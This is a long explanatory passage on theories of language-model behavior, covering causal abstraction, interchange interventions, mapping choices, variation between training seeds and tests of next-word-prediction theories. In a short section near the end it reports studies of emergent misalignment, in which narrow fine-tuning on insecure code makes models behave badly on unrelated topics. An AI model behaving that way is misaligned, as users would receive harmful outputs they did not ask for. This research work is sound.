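To intervene, we first run the network on a second input whose first pair matches, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, and record the values of the first two hidden units, which are both 0. We then rerun the original input with these values in place of 1 and 0. According to the circuit, changing the first gate from 0 to 1 should change the answer to "yes". In the network, all four units of the first hidden layer are now 0, so the output is 0, which also means "yes".

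Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. The simple model's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps it predicts correctly. The larger version in *Causal Abstraction* uses three shapes in place of 0 and 1 and allows more than half a million swaps. The circuit predicts all of them correctly, as expected, because people designed the network by hand to implement that circuit.

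The swaps also rule out the circuit that compares object one with three and two with four, which the outputs alone could not do. For the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, every hidden unit is zero. Objects one and three match in the first input but not in the second, so no hidden unit or group of units can record whether they match.

### Where the circuit goes wrong

The circuit is exactly right when the inputs are 0 or 1, but the network accepts any numbers. Suppose we extend the circuit in the obvious way, by letting the first two gates test whether two numbers are equal. The network's answer is "yes" when

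|d₁ − d₂| ≤ 0.99(d₁ + d₂)

If d₁ is the larger difference, this becomes d₁ − d₂ ≤ 0.99d₁ + 0.99d₂. Collecting terms gives 0.01d₁ ≤ 1.99d₂, or d₁ ≤ 199d₂.

When both pairs match, both differences are zero and the network correctly gives "yes". When only one pair matches, only one difference is zero and it correctly gives "no". When both pairs differ, the answer should be "yes", and the network wrongly gives "no" only if one difference is more than 199 times the other. For instance, the input 0, 200, 0, 1 has differences of 200 and 1, so the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "no".

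Changing the weight of −0.99 cannot remove the error. If the weight is −(1 − ε), the limit is (2 − ε)/ε by the same calculation. With ε = 0.001, the circuit is right until one difference is 1,999 times the other. With ε = 0, the output is always zero and the network gives "yes" for every input.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it hard to assess an explanation that is nearly right. The extended circuit fails the strict definition. *Causal Abstraction* therefore also defines an approximate version, for which researchers choose a measure of disagreement, a distribution of interventions, and a statistic such as the average. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate abstraction as the realistic aim for large models.

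The choice of distribution and statistic matters a lot even in this tiny network. If we draw all four inputs at random between 0 and 1, one difference is more than 199 times the other about 0.7% of the time, so the circuit is right 99.3% of the time. If we choose inputs in which one pair is almost but not quite equal, the circuit can be wrong every time. A worst-case measure would count it as a failure. The random test is also poor because two random numbers are almost never exactly equal, so "always yes" would score 99.3% too.

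Another short theory of this network is that it answers "yes" unless one difference is more than 199 times the other. This theory is right for all numbers (apart from rounding), and it also matches the inside of the network, since the first hidden layer contains both differences. It describes the network as comparing sizes without making mistakes, rather than as testing for sameness and occasionally making them, as the circuit does.

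Geiger and colleagues discuss this choice for a network that almost implements a simple algorithm. We can say the network *misrepresents* two different objects as the same only if we prefer the simple algorithm to a more complicated one that fits it exactly. They suggest we might prefer the simple one because it is more useful for prediction, or because a larger system treats the exceptions as errors and corrects them. For the 13-variable network, the ratio theory is nearly as short as the circuit and more accurate, so it seems the better description of what the network does, though the circuit better describes what the network's designers wanted.

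### Any algorithm in any network

In a network that has learned from examples, the parts rarely line up so neatly with individual units. *Causal Abstraction* gives a simple example in which two units store two inputs, but with their values rotated by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94). Neither unit holds just one input, but rotating the axes back recovers both.

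When researchers trained a network on the puzzle about pairs, they could not match groups of its units to the gates. They then used a program to search for a rotation of each layer, and found one under which the circuit predicted the effects of swaps. But once we allow rotations, we have to decide which other mappings to allow.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also compares the first pair, but the output doesn't depend on the result, and no part of the circuit compares the second pair. However, the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the second, so a mapping can use these two values to define a variable for "the second pair matches". With this mapping, and under suitable interventions, the circuit behaves exactly like the three-gate one, even though it seems to use a different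 method. The interventions are complicated because they have to change which inputs a variable depends on as well as its value.

In the early 1990s, John Searle claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the steps of the program. The usual reply is that a real implementation would also have to respond correctly under other conditions, such as if the user pressed another key. Causal abstraction makes this demand precise by requiring the right response to every matching intervention.

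The demand is too weak if the mapping is unlimited. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The two most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that each layer can be set to produce any possible answer. The others are that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can. An unlimited mapping can then use the numbers in a layer to identify the input, calculate whatever intermediate result the algorithm needs, and store it as a new variable. When someone changes that variable, the mapping can translate the change back into numbers that lead to the answer the algorithm would give.

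The 13-variable network doesn't satisfy the first assumption because it discards information, so we could rule out the circuit that pairs the objects differently. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly discards nothing, if we ignore rounding. With a powerful enough mapping, we could not rule out any algorithm that gives the right answers.

They also trained such mappings. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the person who isn't giving. They tested it on Pythia models, of which only the larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. A non-linear mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size *before training*, when their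 weights were random.

This goes beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. Since a random network cannot complete the sentence, the mapping itself must be performing much of the computation.

The choice of mapping also affected conclusions about where a network stores its results. In a small network trained on the puzzle about pairs, linear mappings, which here are essentially rotations, matched the gates well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear mappings, the drop disappeared. Someone who used only linear mappings might have concluded that the network no longer used these comparisons by the third layer.

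Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the powerful mappings are hard to find in practice. They report that Sutter and colleagues could not train these mappings even with multi-layered networks, but training failed for only one of the three algorithms tested on the puzzle about pairs, one that begins by copying the first object.

### Which mappings explain something

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping, but they deny that every implementation explains something. If we wanted to explain only a fixed list of answers from one network, they think we could ask for little more than such a mapping. But people usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. A good explanation helps predict this, so the mappings that explain are the ones that continue to work in new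 cases.

For example, they imagine a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the three-gate method and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the comparison was less general than we thought.

In one experiment that supports this reply, Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its accuracy was low, and it seems to have memorized facts about particular names. By contrast, according to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and others found in 2025 that variables located with linear mappings helped predict a model's behavior on new versions of a task.

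However, the new cases have to differ in kind from the training cases, and nobody has said by how much. The perfect score for random networks came from test sentences that were outside the training set but used familiar names. Even with new names, a mapping powerful enough to learn the task in general might pass, because it would be solving the task by itself.

We can rule out the random networks with less work by running them without any intervention. The algorithm predicts "Juana", but a network with random weights has no tendency to write that. An algorithm should at least be a good theory of a network's behavior before anyone looks for it inside the network.

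This test is no help with a network that does solve the task, where many algorithms give the same answers. One way to choose between them is to charge for the mapping as well as the theory:

total length = L(algorithm) + L(mapping) + L(results of swaps given both)

Suppose the vectors in a network contain 1,024 numbers, and a linear mapping locates one yes/no variable along a single direction. Stating the direction takes 1,024 numbers, or about 16,000 bits at 16 bits each. That is far longer than a list of 1,000 yes/no answers, which takes only 1,000 bits. But 1,000 prompts allow about a million swaps of one prompt's value into another's, and listing a yes/no result for each takes about a million bits. A linear mapping could easily shorten that description, whereas a mapping that is itself a large network might add more bits than it removes.

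Sutter and colleagues are less hopeful about finding a principled way to penalize complexity. Researchers had the same problem with *probes*, small programs trained to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal numbers. A powerful probe can memorize the answers instead of finding them in the network. Researchers proposed several remedies, including description length, but never agreed on one.

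Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings. This is reasonable because a layer typically begins by multiplying its input by weights and adding up the results, so it can easily use information available in linear form. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear mappings also rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas powerful non-linear mappings scored nearly 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them toward linear mappings, but that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear mappings were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task.

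Some networks don't store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which small networks learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks used a direction for each symbol and a scale for each position. If, for illustration, an A in first place added 1 in the A direction and an A in second place added 0.1, two As would give 1.1. We would have to subtract the larger part first to tell whether there was an A in second place. No linear mapping can do this for every position.

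That experiment used small networks built for a simple task. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large language model trained on text stores a variable of this kind non-linearly. This supports starting with linear mappings, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who search only with linear mappings will mostly find variables stored linearly.

### When nothing inside matches

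Suppose researchers examine a network and find nothing that matches the log-odds formula. No unit, direction or group of units tracks how many film reviews support the length rule. An *instrumentalist* would say that this doesn't matter, because the formula was only a tool for predicting outputs. A *realist* would want the formula to describe something that exists. Similar positions exist in neuroscience. *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2018) describes antirealists for whom talk of computation in the brain is at best a helpful gloss and at worst a misleading metaphor.

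Dennett took a position between the two, which he called mild realism. He held that a pattern in behavior is really there if it makes the behavior easier to describe, even if no single part of the mechanism corresponds to it. He accepted that, on this view, two people could find different patterns in the same behavior, each with its own exceptions, and there might be no fact about which of them was right.

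Such ties should be less common with networks. The circuits that pair the objects differently are tied if we look only at their outputs, but looking at the hidden units is enough to tell them apart. We can rarely do this with a person's beliefs.

A purely behavioral theory can still make causal claims, as long as they are about the input. We can set the number of film reviews in a prompt to four or twelve, and the formula predicts how the probability of following the length rule will change. The formula is in effect a causal abstraction that leaves out every hidden unit and keeps one cause and one effect. *Causal Abstraction* notes that interchange intervention accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy on outputs if each swap uses values from the same input. But the claim is well defined only if the number of reviews is a proportional cause, so that swapping in twelve different reviews makes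 little difference.

Without an internal match, the theory doesn't show that its parameters are things in the network, so we have no reason to think that, for instance, anyone could find the formula's b and edit it. The theory also gives no reason to expect the same behavior after fine-tuning, which may disturb whatever produces the pattern.

A description that matches only a network's outputs supports few claims about unfamiliar kinds of input. For example, a table of all 16 answers to the puzzle about pairs makes no comparisons, yet every answer in it fits the rule "yes if the relation is the same in both pairs." Someone who knew only the outputs might expect the rule to hold when arrows replace the zeros and ones, but someone who had seen the table would not. A match between the description and the network's internal workings is therefore extra evidence about new cases, and a behavioral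 theory without that match needs more tests to make up for it.

Richmond (2022) argues in *How Computation Explains* that computational explanations of the brain succeed because they help scientists build clear models of its causal structure, and that we can see this without a theory of what computation really is. The same seems true of a formula for a network's behavior. Researchers can test whether the line stays straight at twenty examples without first deciding whether the network is really weighing evidence.

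But instrumentalists have some reason for doubt when a formula keeps passing such tests. If it predicts well for new topics, new wordings and new numbers of examples, something about the network must make its outputs follow the formula, even if the cause is spread over many layers and matches no single variable. It is also hard to show that nothing inside the network matches the formula. A search limited to linear mappings will miss anything the network stores in another form, and a search that allows any mapping will find almost any algorithm that gives the right answers. A failure to find a match means little unless the researchers specify which mappings they tried.

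## Theories that hold across models and training runs

A model's weights specify only that model, but people who ask about behavior often want to know about related networks too. They ask whether a flaw will persist after the next round of fine-tuning, whether the smaller and cheaper version also has it, or whether it was an accident of one training run.

Even someone who could run a network on every possible prompt would learn only about that network, while a theory can cover many. This may be the strongest reply to the redundancy argument, because it doesn't rely on limits on computing power or human understanding. But it works only if different networks behave alike, and researchers have to find out by experiment how far they do.

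### Pegs and money

Philosophers used the same reasoning about minds long before language models existed. In "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A square peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that the peg and board are rigid and the peg's diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round hole. Someone could instead list every atom in the peg and board, calculate all the paths the atoms could take, and deduce that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought this was a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. It obscures the two facts that matter, rigidity and shape, and applies only to this peg. The geometrical explanation also applies to steel or plastic pegs.

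Jerry Fodor had made a similar argument about whole sciences in "Special Sciences" (1974). Under Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. People have paid each other with coins, strings of shell beads, banknotes and signatures on checks, which have nothing physical in common that sets them apart from everything else. A physicist could therefore describe any single payment completely and still be unable to state a law about money.

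Different lower-level structures can produce the same higher-level pattern, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Networks have this property in a trivial form. In the 13-variable network that judges whether two pairs match, we can swap two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing any output. Each of the two hidden layers has four units, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so 24 × 24 = 576 different lists of weights produce identical behavior. A single layer of 1,024 units has about 10²⁶⁴⁰ possible orders.

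Reordering a network's units hardly counts as a new way of producing its behavior. Networks from separate training runs differ in more than the order of their units, and their outputs aren't exactly the same. We can't assume that two training runs produce networks with the same general patterns of behavior, as we can assume that a steel peg is as rigid as a wooden one.

### A hundred copies of BERT

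*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) was an early warning that fine-tuned copies of the same model can generalize differently. The study fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started with the same BERT weights and saw the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier differed.

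On a standard test of 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that a model would get wrong if it relied on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. On pairs with the nouns swapped like this, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

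Neither the weights of one copy nor a theory fitted to that copy would have been a good guide to how the other 99 handled swapped sentences. The spread between runs also shows that some behaviors have no general theory to find, at least at the level of "BERT fine-tuned on this task".

Some apparent differences between runs come from the test rather than the networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would have been an estimated 0.21 points if the test had covered the whole distribution of examples. Most of the variation therefore came from which examples happened to be in the test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all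 of the variation came from real differences between the networks.

### Fifty runs from scratch

The BERT copies shared all their training up to fine-tuning, which is a short final stage. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated training from the start. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, which gave them ten networks at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the networks trained on the same 300 billion tokens, but with different initial weights and the text in a different order.

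Average scores were stable. By the researchers' criterion, only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both of them at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their error during training. Individual answers were much less stable. To compare them, the researchers used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

After full training, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5 between runs. For a question with four equally popular answers, where chance agreement is 25%, this means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. A theory of these models' average scores would therefore carry over well from one run to the next, but a theory of which questions they get right would need a lot of correction.

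Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probability distributions of five of the ten runs at each size. They measured the distance between two runs by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for runs with probabilities p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two training runs' predictions is zero if the predictions are identical. If one run gives "sugar" 80% and "milk" 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4), or about 0.13 bits.

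For a short time at the start of training, every network gave nearly equal probability to every token. The runs then converged sharply between steps 16 and 256, moved apart until about step 2,000, then slowly converged again. Larger networks came back together faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they were further apart at the end of training than before it began.

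The early convergence has a simple explanation. At that stage, the networks mostly give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text, whatever came before it. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes what usually happens next, based on work by Tyler Chang and others. The networks come to resemble a *bigram* model, which predicts a word from the single word before it:

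p("iguana" after "that") = count("that iguana") / count("that")

Early in training, language models predict words roughly according to how often each word appears in the training text. They later come to resemble models that use the previous two words, then three, then four. Researchers have found this sequence in networks of several sizes trained on different texts. The word-frequency formula is a formal theory of behavior that contains no network weights, yet for a brief period it predicts the output of every run fairly well, including runs that nobody has started yet. However, it applies only to networks that are not yet trained enough to be useful.

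Some newer studies repeat their experiments across random seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks with 3 billion weights were first trained on artificial sequences of brackets. The bracket training raised their average score on ordinary tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three runs, while its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. From a single run, the researchers might have concluded that bracket training improves grammar or that it harms it.

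*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a temporary failure in PolyPythias models with 160 million weights. Partway through training, the models prefer the wrong name in sentences that repeat a name, such as the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. Accuracy dipped in all nine runs, and replacing the repeated name with a different one shifted every run toward the right answer. At the worst point, however, one run was right 14.7% of the time and another 36.3%. The theory that accuracy will dip because of the repeated name held for all nine runs, but the depth of the dip had to be measured in each.

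Summary figures can hide disagreement between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. The median disagreement was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one percentage point for accuracies well above chance. But the scale is designed to compress scores below 50%, so by its formula, two seeds that scored 20% and 45% would differ by only about 0.03.

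Three runs are also very few. If all three agree, the calculation for tests without failures gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the share of runs that behave differently. The bound falls to 28% with nine agreeing runs and to 3% with a hundred. The calculation assumes the runs are a random sample and doesn't include any theoretical reason to expect agreement, so such reasons matter a great deal.

### Why runs agree on some things

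The main reason to expect agreement is that the runs share a goal and a body of text. In training, a network's average error on text with true probabilities p is

H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where q stands for the network's probabilities and H(p) is the unavoidable uncertainty of the text. The second term is zero only if q equals p. As Fehlauer and colleagues point out, networks that fitted the text perfectly would all have the same output distribution, whatever their weights.

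Real networks fall short of this, and two training runs can disagree more even as both become more accurate. Suppose the correct probability for "sugar" is 90%, and both runs start at 1%, based only on how common the word is. If one run reaches 60% and the other 80%, both have improved, but they no longer agree.

The formula also helps explain where runs disagree. Errors on rare words contribute little to the average, so training does little to constrain how a network handles them. It doesn't directly constrain how the network handles kinds of text that never appear in training. The BERT copies could do well in training by checking for shared words, and few training examples penalized those that did. We should therefore expect theories to transfer best for behavior that training text tests often. They should transfer worst for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ in kind from the training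 examples and are often the inputs safety researchers care about most.

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have argued that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. They wanted to explain why networks that recognize objects well resemble parts of the brain. The puzzle about pairs illustrates the idea, since its version with zeros and ones has 16 possible inputs and therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for answering yes or no. A task that fixes the answers for eight inputs leaves 256 of those rules, while a task that fixes 15 leaves only two.

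This counts rules, not mechanisms, and several mechanisms can implement the same rule. Cao and Yamins also expect fewer mechanisms, since a network has limited capacity and must be able to learn its solution. That is plausible, but larger networks have more capacity, which should allow more solutions. The evidence is mixed. Larger PolyPythias networks agreed more with each other, while the larger BERT varied more after fine-tuning. This may be because 300 billion tokens constrained the PolyPythias networks, while only a few thousand sentence pairs constrained the BERT models.

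Simon and colleagues list universal phenomena, such as similar internal representations in different networks, among their evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible. They compare these to critical phenomena in physics, where very different materials behave alike near certain transitions. They also remark that such regularities have become more visible as developers settled on the same best practices. If everyone trains a transformer on much the same web text, some of the similarities may come from those shared choices, and a theory based on them could fail when somebody changes the architecture or the data.

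Models can behave alike even when the components responsible are in different places. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched models of four sizes, each trained with nine random seeds, for attention components that focus on the immediately preceding token. These components appeared in every model after roughly 2 billion training tokens, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in their strength. Their position in the network varied much more. A claim about when they appear is therefore true of dozens of models, unlike a claim that the second component in layer three does this, which is true of only one set of weights.

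### The jade objection

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used multiple realizability to argue against its supporters in "Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction" (1992). He argued that if a kind is realized in very different ways, observations of some members tell us little about the others, so the kind supports no laws of its own. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. If a million pieces of jade all turned out to be green, but every one was jadeite, we would have no good reason to expect a piece of nephrite to be green. Kim recommended separate laws for each realizer.

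The BERT copies show that this can happen. The copies that score 84% on the standard test seemed to form a natural group until somebody tested them on sentences with the subjects and objects swapped. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies fall into two groups. One group makes some use of syntax, while the other treats a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. Training had led the groups into separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. A researcher who happened to study ten copies from one basin could not have safely generalized to all the copies, just as someone with a million pieces of jadeite could not safely generalize to all jade.

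Even so, Kim's remedy gives little support to the redundancy argument. It requires one theory for the copies that use syntax and another for the copies that count words. Two theories would then cover 100 networks, and a few dozen swapped sentences would be enough to decide which one applies to a new copy. These smaller kinds are still far above the level of individual weights, unless every run turns out to be its own kind. If that happened, the argument from generality would fail. The PolyPythias results suggest that small models are some way toward having a separate kind for every run, at least in their answers to individual questions.

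Ned Block replied to Kim in 1997 that different realizers can still have something in common if selection, learning or design produced them, because these processes keep only what does a certain job. Nothing selected jadeite and nephrite for being green, but training does select networks for predicting text, so we have a reason to generalize about how well they predict it. That reason applies only to what training selects for, so it would not have helped anyone predict the BERT copies' answers to swapped sentences.

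### Depth as well as breadth

Elliott Sober accepted much of Putnam's example but rejected its conclusion. In "The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism" (1999), he argued that the atomic explanation does explain why the peg won't go through the hole, even if it includes more than most people want to know. Sober thought that scientists legitimately want both the breadth of the geometrical explanation, which covers more pegs, and the depth of the atomic one, and that no objective rule makes the broader explanation better.

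Sober seems right, and defenders of theories of behavior should not go as far as Putnam's claim that the detailed explanation is terrible. When a company finds that its chatbot gave out a customer's address, it needs to know what went wrong in that chatbot. A law that covers 50 other models might not help, and an engineer who traced the error through the weights would have a better explanation for that purpose.

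If a theory correctly describes networks other than the one whose weights we have, it adds something to those weights. This answers the redundancy argument's claim that a theory adds nothing, and even someone who usually prefers depth to breadth can accept it.

### The next model

A more practical worry is that findings about language models go out of date. A developer may replace a model before researchers have worked out how it behaves, so critics might fairly question the value of a law about last year's models.

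*Emergent misalignment* is the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in which it first became known. But only two of the 12 open models they tested, which ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion weights, showed it consistently across seeds. "Fine-tuning on insecure code makes language models misbehave" is therefore a poor general law. Schreiber and Goldstein found a more useful one, that larger models are more susceptible. They also found that stopping the fine-tuning early often avoids the problem.

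The worry applies even more strongly to weights, since an old network's exact weights don't by themselves let us predict how its successor will behave. A theory's formula can still hold for the new model even if its fitted numbers change. Suppose the log-odds formula for the film reviews fits three generations of models, and b has risen by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in size. If b is now 0.5 and a stays at −4, we can predict, though we might be wrong, that a model ten times larger will have b = 0.75 and will reach 50% after five or six examples instead of eight.

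Theories that start from the training objective are the most likely to last, because developers change the objective less often than they change the model. One example is the 2024 account by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues of why models do better on probable text. The theories most likely to fail on new models are curves fitted to one product. This risk is a good reason to test theories on several generations of models and to include model size or training data in the formula, but it doesn't support the idea that one network's weights would have been enough without a theory.

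### Running the training again

A defender of the redundancy argument can extend it to training. The weights may describe only one network, but the training code, data and seed are also fully specified, and together they determine the weights. Anyone who wants to know about another network in the family can change the seed and train it. On this view, a theory of the family only approximates what the training program already determines.

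The random seed alone does not quite determine the trained network. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one bit of a network's initial weights led to a substantially different trained network. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, though runs quickly become less sensitive to them as training continues. Rounding differences between chips can be such a disturbance, so an exact rerun has to control the order of every addition.

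Engineers can make a training run exactly reproducible, but this slows it down. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes such a run, which took 27.8 days, with its chips running at about a tenth of the efficiency that faster, non-reproducible routines would have allowed. The slowdown can be smaller. *DASH* (2026) reports that making the attention calculation reproducible reduces its speed by up to 37.9%, offers a way to recover part of that loss, and says that companies increasingly train this way as standard practice. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. The extended argument is therefore right that the training program can serve as an exact model, at least for those who have the code, the data and the chips.

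But an exact rerun produces the weights we already had. To learn about the family, we have to change something, and each changed run gives us only one more network. We had the same difficulty with prompts, but a prompt takes seconds and a training run takes weeks. Suppose a developer has 20 sources of text and wants to know which to include. Training on each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations in turn, at 27.8 days each, would take about 80,000 years, or 8,000 with routines ten times as fast.

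Instead of trying every combination, it is usually sensible for a developer to train a few small models on a few combinations and extrapolate to the large one. The extrapolation needs a formula that relates the small models to the large one and the tested combinations to the untested ones, and that formula is a theory of the family of models.

Theories can also help predict the effects of new training data before anyone trains on it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses a model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure how far prompts are from the fine-tuning data. In all 12 settings, closer prompts tended to get more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores after it. Both methods need the original model's weights, but they predict the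 behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet. A correlation only ranks the prompts, though. Fine-tuning one model to check also takes fairly little compute, so the method would be most useful to someone with a thousand candidate datasets.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the fullest case for a theory of training. They complain that most researchers treat a finished model as fixed and ask why it gave a certain output, an approach they consider useful to a company but scientifically limited. They would rather ask why the model developed the behavior, because an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces. They want researchers to be able to predict a property before training ends, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they choose.

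Data attribution, the attempt to find which training examples caused a behavior, shows why rerunning the training program doesn't settle what we want to know. We could ask what would happen on average if we reshuffled the data and retrained the model without a certain example, or how that example affected this particular model, given the actual order of the training data. The answers can differ because later examples have more influence. Somebody has to decide which differences between runs count as noise before either question makes sense, and the training code doesn't contain that decision.

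Biderman and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers used a theory to decide which training runs were worth doing. Chen and others noticed that an internal representation of syntax appears suddenly during training, shortly before grammatical ability improves. They suspected that the representation caused the improvement, and confirmed it by training models in which they changed when the representation appeared. They needed the training program for this, but rerunning it unchanged would only have shown them the same sequence again.

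The program that Biderman and colleagues propose is still mostly unrealized. Developers can use scaling laws to predict a model's average error and plan expensive runs. But without training a large model, nobody can reliably predict which passages it will memorize. There is also no known training method that makes an image generator show women in a chosen share of its pictures of a profession. Using that share in the training images doesn't work.

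Some skeptics think training is too random for a theory to succeed. Biderman and colleagues answer that partial theories already make useful predictions, and that physicists and geneticists have good theories of highly random processes. This is a fair answer to the claim that randomness rules out theory, but it doesn't show that any given behavior will be predictable early enough to matter. Van der Wal and colleagues could recognize their two failed runs from statistics of the weights, even with a method fitted to smaller models. But they could do so reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late for stopping a failed run to save much training.

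## Formal theories of language model behavior that have been tested

So far, this report has mostly used an invented film-review formula in place of a real theory. Researchers have also tested real theories, with mixed results. The most important considerations in judging a theory are whether it predicted something before anyone ran the network and whether a cruder rule would have predicted the same thing.

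### Why probable answers should be easier

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) begin their analysis of language models with the task the models are trained on, predicting the next word in internet text. They compare this to studying an animal through the problems it evolved to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds.

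Suppose a user asks a model to decode a message in rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Only one answer is right, so it shouldn't matter how common that answer is as a piece of text. But a language model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and P(output) measures how common the answer is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so commonness would make no difference. A trained network is unlikely to decode perfectly, so common answers should have an advantage.

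One of the test sentences ended in "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns "bjy" a probability 90 times as high if the original word was "owl" as if it was "own", but that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end the sentence. The odds are then 1,000 to 90 in favor of "own", so the model gives the wrong word a probability of about 92%. GPT-4 answered "own".

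McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text and when the task is common on the internet, and that the probability of the input would have a smaller effect. These are claims at Marr's computational level, so they don't imply that a network multiplies the two factors.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks through OpenAI's commercial service, without access to the weights. To vary the probability of the answers, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words of the result. GPT-4 scored as follows:

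| Task | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probable sentence: 51% | Improbable sentence: 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Probable sentence: 97% | Improbable sentence: 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Probable sentence: 83% | Improbable sentence: 28% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetically: 80% | In reverse: 32% |

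Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29. They tested 30 lists of each length, so these percentages represent 29 and 5 correct answers.

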